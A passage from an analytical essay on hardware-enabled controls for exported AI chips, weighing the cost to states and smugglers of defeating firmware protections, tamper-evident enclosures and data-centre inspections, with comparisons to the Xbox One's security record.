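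Research also destroys chips, which matters less to a large buyer. At the April list price, each GPU's share of a B300 server is about $69,000. Destroying 100 GPUs would cost $6.9 million, less than 4% of the $180 million budget. An operator can also run experiments in parallel. A glitch search that takes one machine 30 days would take 100 machines about seven hours.

Insiders can make much of this research unnecessary. One proposed defence encrypts the firmware a chip needs and destroys the key if somebody opens the chip's enclosure. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak that firmware and so unlock every chip. Prosecutors already suspect insiders of helping smugglers. In March 2026 they announced the arrest of a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, charged with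 masterminding a $2.5 billion scheme (Fortune, 2026).

A state can also put pressure on suppliers. Ansari considers this more serious than laboratory work because a backdoor inserted during design, manufacture or packaging could end up in an entire production run. The cost per chip would then be close to zero. Governments can also apply pressure openly. China's internet regulator has demanded answers about alleged US backdoors in graphics chips, according to Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025). If a regulator required design documents as a condition of sale, its country's laboratories would have a head start.

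How far an attacker can go depends partly on whether it needs to keep the attack secret. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert attackers, who would stop if they expected to be caught, from overt ones, who don't mind. Their cases look roughly like this:

| Attacker | People available | What still restrains it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator breaking domestic rules in secret | A few trusted employees | Inspections, whistleblowers and prosecution |
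| State breaking a treaty in secret | Perhaps hundreds of specialists | Inspections and foreign intelligence |
| State that has openly abandoned the rules | Perhaps thousands of specialists | The time and cost of altering each chip, and retaliation |

The number for operators may be too low. Petrie and Aarne note that dozens of Volkswagen employees were involved in modifying its cars to cheat emissions tests.

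### Incentives that protected the Xbox

Without something like Xbox Live to make owners update, an exploit for one version of an accelerator's firmware may stay useful for the life of the chip. Expiring licences would help only until someone attacked the licence check.

American prosecutors can deter only people within their reach, such as those they charged in Florida over an alleged front company that shipped 400 A100 GPUs to China. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China. A government that wants the chips also has no reason to punish people for unlocking them. In October 2026, restricted B300s turned up in the network of a state-owned company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

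Border enforcement reduces the number of smuggled chips, and so N, but it also makes each one worth more, which raises the reward for defeating a built-in control. The Next Web attributed the April price rise partly to the Supermicro arrest and the wider crackdown.

Microsoft's Developer Mode gave hobbyists a legal way to run their own programs. The nearest equivalent for Chinese AI companies was renting restricted chips in other countries, which US rules still generally permitted in April 2026, according to Epoch AI. In November the United States moved to close off that access. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company called GPU Mart said the new rule had driven a surge in B300 sales. This is only one company's account, but it is consistent with former renters now having to buy. The United States still allows some legal sales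 of the older H200 to China, case by case, according to Faisal.

Renting doesn't meet all of the demand for chips, just as Developer Mode didn't satisfy pirates. Still, removing any legal option gives more people a reason to attack the chips.

### Inspecting data centres

Microsoft could not have inspected tens of millions of consoles in people's homes. AI chips are much easier to find because, as Aarne and Petrie (2025) note in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a fairly small number of multinational companies hold the vast majority of them in a limited number of large data centres.

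Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. Suppose that a data centre has 10,000 chips and its operator has altered some of them. If inspectors pick chips at random and always recognise an altered one, they need to examine this many:

| Altered chips | Chips to examine for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 | About 2,600 |
| 100 | About 290 |
| 1,000 | About 30 |

An operator could probably hide ten altered chips from random inspections, but not a thousand. Random inspections are therefore well suited to enforcing rules about large training runs, which need thousands of chips. They are much less useful against an attacker who only needs to break one chip, for example to steal a model or extract a shared secret.

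Recognising an altered chip may be the hardest part. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this check as easy if the chips are already tamper-evident, meaning any alteration leaves a visible or measurable trace. But a glitch attack through the power supply might leave no trace on the die, and an operator could remove the extra wiring before an inspection.

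Inspectors can also be shown the wrong equipment. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the Supermicro indictment, which alleges that the defendants shipped the real servers to China and then filled a site with non-working replicas, complete with labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. The paper recommends testing whether the equipment runs. Attestation is a stronger check, which a replica would fail unless somebody had extracted the real chip's key.

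They also suggest that inspectors request individual chips by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to a nearby US embassy or similar office. A chip that is secretly in another country would probably arrive late. Data centres already swap out faulty chips, and one US supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 GPUs a year, so a few extra removals shouldn't be a great burden. Nobody uses this method for export controls yet.

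All of these checks require access. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls, has few resources for inspections abroad. The White House requested $450 million for the whole agency for 2027, which is less than an attacker could justify spending on research for a single attack on 10,000 chips at April's prices. Inspectors also can't visit a site they don't know about. Avellar and Grunewald cite Iraq, where international inspections that concentrated on individual facilities failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s.

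Manufacturers have some leverage because data-centre hardware breaks and owners want support. Epoch AI reports that one broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was so large that Nvidia staff had to inspect the installation, but still counts it among the reported smuggling cases. Nvidia says it doesn't service smuggled chips, but Tom's Hardware concluded from the number on sale that owners find support elsewhere. Gamers Nexus found independent repair shops in China that salvage parts from dead boards. Restricted chips are evidently still usable without the manufacturer's support, though they are more expensive to run.

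### Sealed enclosures

An enclosure around the accelerator could give inspectors evidence of tampering. Petrie and Aarne describe walls containing a fine conductive mesh, whose electrical properties change if someone cuts or drills through the walls. A tamper-evident enclosure records or shows the damage. A tamper-responsive one also wipes the chip's keys or destroys the chip, for instance with a voltage surge.

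Tamper evidence can be enough while a state wants to appear compliant. A state that openly abandons an agreement won't care about broken seals, so only a tamper response, or some other barrier on the chip, would stop it from using the chips it has. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes requiring a tamper response on exported chips in case a foreign government seizes them, but notes that no existing standard covers tamper protection suitable for AI chips.

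Heat makes data-centre chips especially hard to seal against tampering. Manufacturers have sold sealed security modules for decades, but a B200 GPU can give off as much as 1,200 watts, so its enclosure has to let air or liquid through without letting an attacker's tools in. Enclosing a whole rack would be easier, but a single break-in would expose every chip inside, and technicians would have to open the seal to replace a failed part.

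Petrie and Aarne found four sealed devices on sale with the top rating under FIPS 140, a US government security standard, and found no public report of anyone breaking one. This evidence has the same weakness as the Xbox One's clean record, because nobody knows how many capable people have tried. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but say it is hard to estimate how much defeating each additional device would cost.

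### Testing before deployment

Attack testing by outsiders could provide some of the missing estimates. Aarne and Petrie propose giving researchers randomly selected devices to attack and rewarding them for the flaws they find. They would also authorise teams, including intelligence agencies, to try to compromise the factories. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also proposes routine audits against a standard modelled on FIPS but written for AI hardware.

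*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites hardware security academics who said that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. When the paper came out, Nvidia had no programme that paid for reports of flaws, and companies with such programmes rarely offered more than $100,000, so an attacker with $180 million could easily outbid them.

Testing has to come before mass production because nobody can correct a flaw in the boot ROM afterwards. The same paper calculates that replacing four million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre GPUs that Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. Even a large testing programme would cost a tiny fraction of that. Testing can show how long a skilled team with a known budget needed to break a chip, and how much repeating the attack on a second chip cost, but it can't prove that the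 chip is secure.

Experts disagree about how much to trust the chip if a state owns it. Ansari thinks the hardware should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and other private groups, and leave evidence if a state cheats. The more pessimistic *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that security features on AI chips will have irreparable flaws unless governments and manufacturers make a major effort. It favours separate devices, such as network monitors that both sides have examined, which can be simple and slow because they don't have to perform like an AI chip.

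Petrie and Aarne's proposal, with its guarantee processor and sealed enclosure, falls somewhere in between in how much it relies on the hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would rely on it least. Its proposed treaty calls for continuous on-site verification and would require powering off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify well enough.

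Much of this disagreement is about c, the cost of unlocking each chip once an attack has been found. If a state's laboratory had to spend $100,000 per chip, few restrictions would be worth removing at scale, but at $500 it could unlock a whole data centre. No public test has measured c for an accelerator.

### Delay, cost and detection

A control can be useful against a state even if the state eventually breaks it. It may delay the break until the chips matter less, make each chip too expensive to alter, or make alterations likely to be discovered.

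Delaying an attacker is valuable because chips become outdated. Petrie and Aarne cite an Epoch AI analysis suggesting that a generation of accelerators stops being useful for the most advanced AI work 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. Suppose the $20,000 gain per chip in the first example builds up evenly over three years, and the control holds for the first two. The attacker then gains only $6,667 per chip, and the amount worth spending on research falls from $180 million to about $47 million.

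But old chips don't always lose value as they age, and buyers who can't get new ones will pay to unlock them. Tom's Hardware reported that the price of servers with Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, roughly tripled in China in 2026, to as much as 600,000 yuan.

The Xbox One resisted hardware hacking for twelve years, which is direct evidence of delay, but against a different kind of attacker. A state wouldn't wait a decade to begin. The two years Gaasedelen spent on the boot ROM are a better guide to how long a state would need, though a well-funded team could probably have worked faster than one newcomer to glitching.

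The record is less encouraging on cost. Two years of one researcher's time, at an assumed $250,000 a year, would cost $500,000, or about 0.3% of the $180 million budget. The parts for repeating the attack seem to cost less than Microsoft's $600 target, and even that target would be far too low for a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars.

The Xbox One provides almost no evidence about detection. Microsoft could check consoles only through Xbox Live, and a console with a compromised boot ROM can send it false information. Nuclear inspections are a closer precedent. Petrie and Aarne report that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but they doubt anyone could do the same to a large share of a data centre's accelerators without being noticed.
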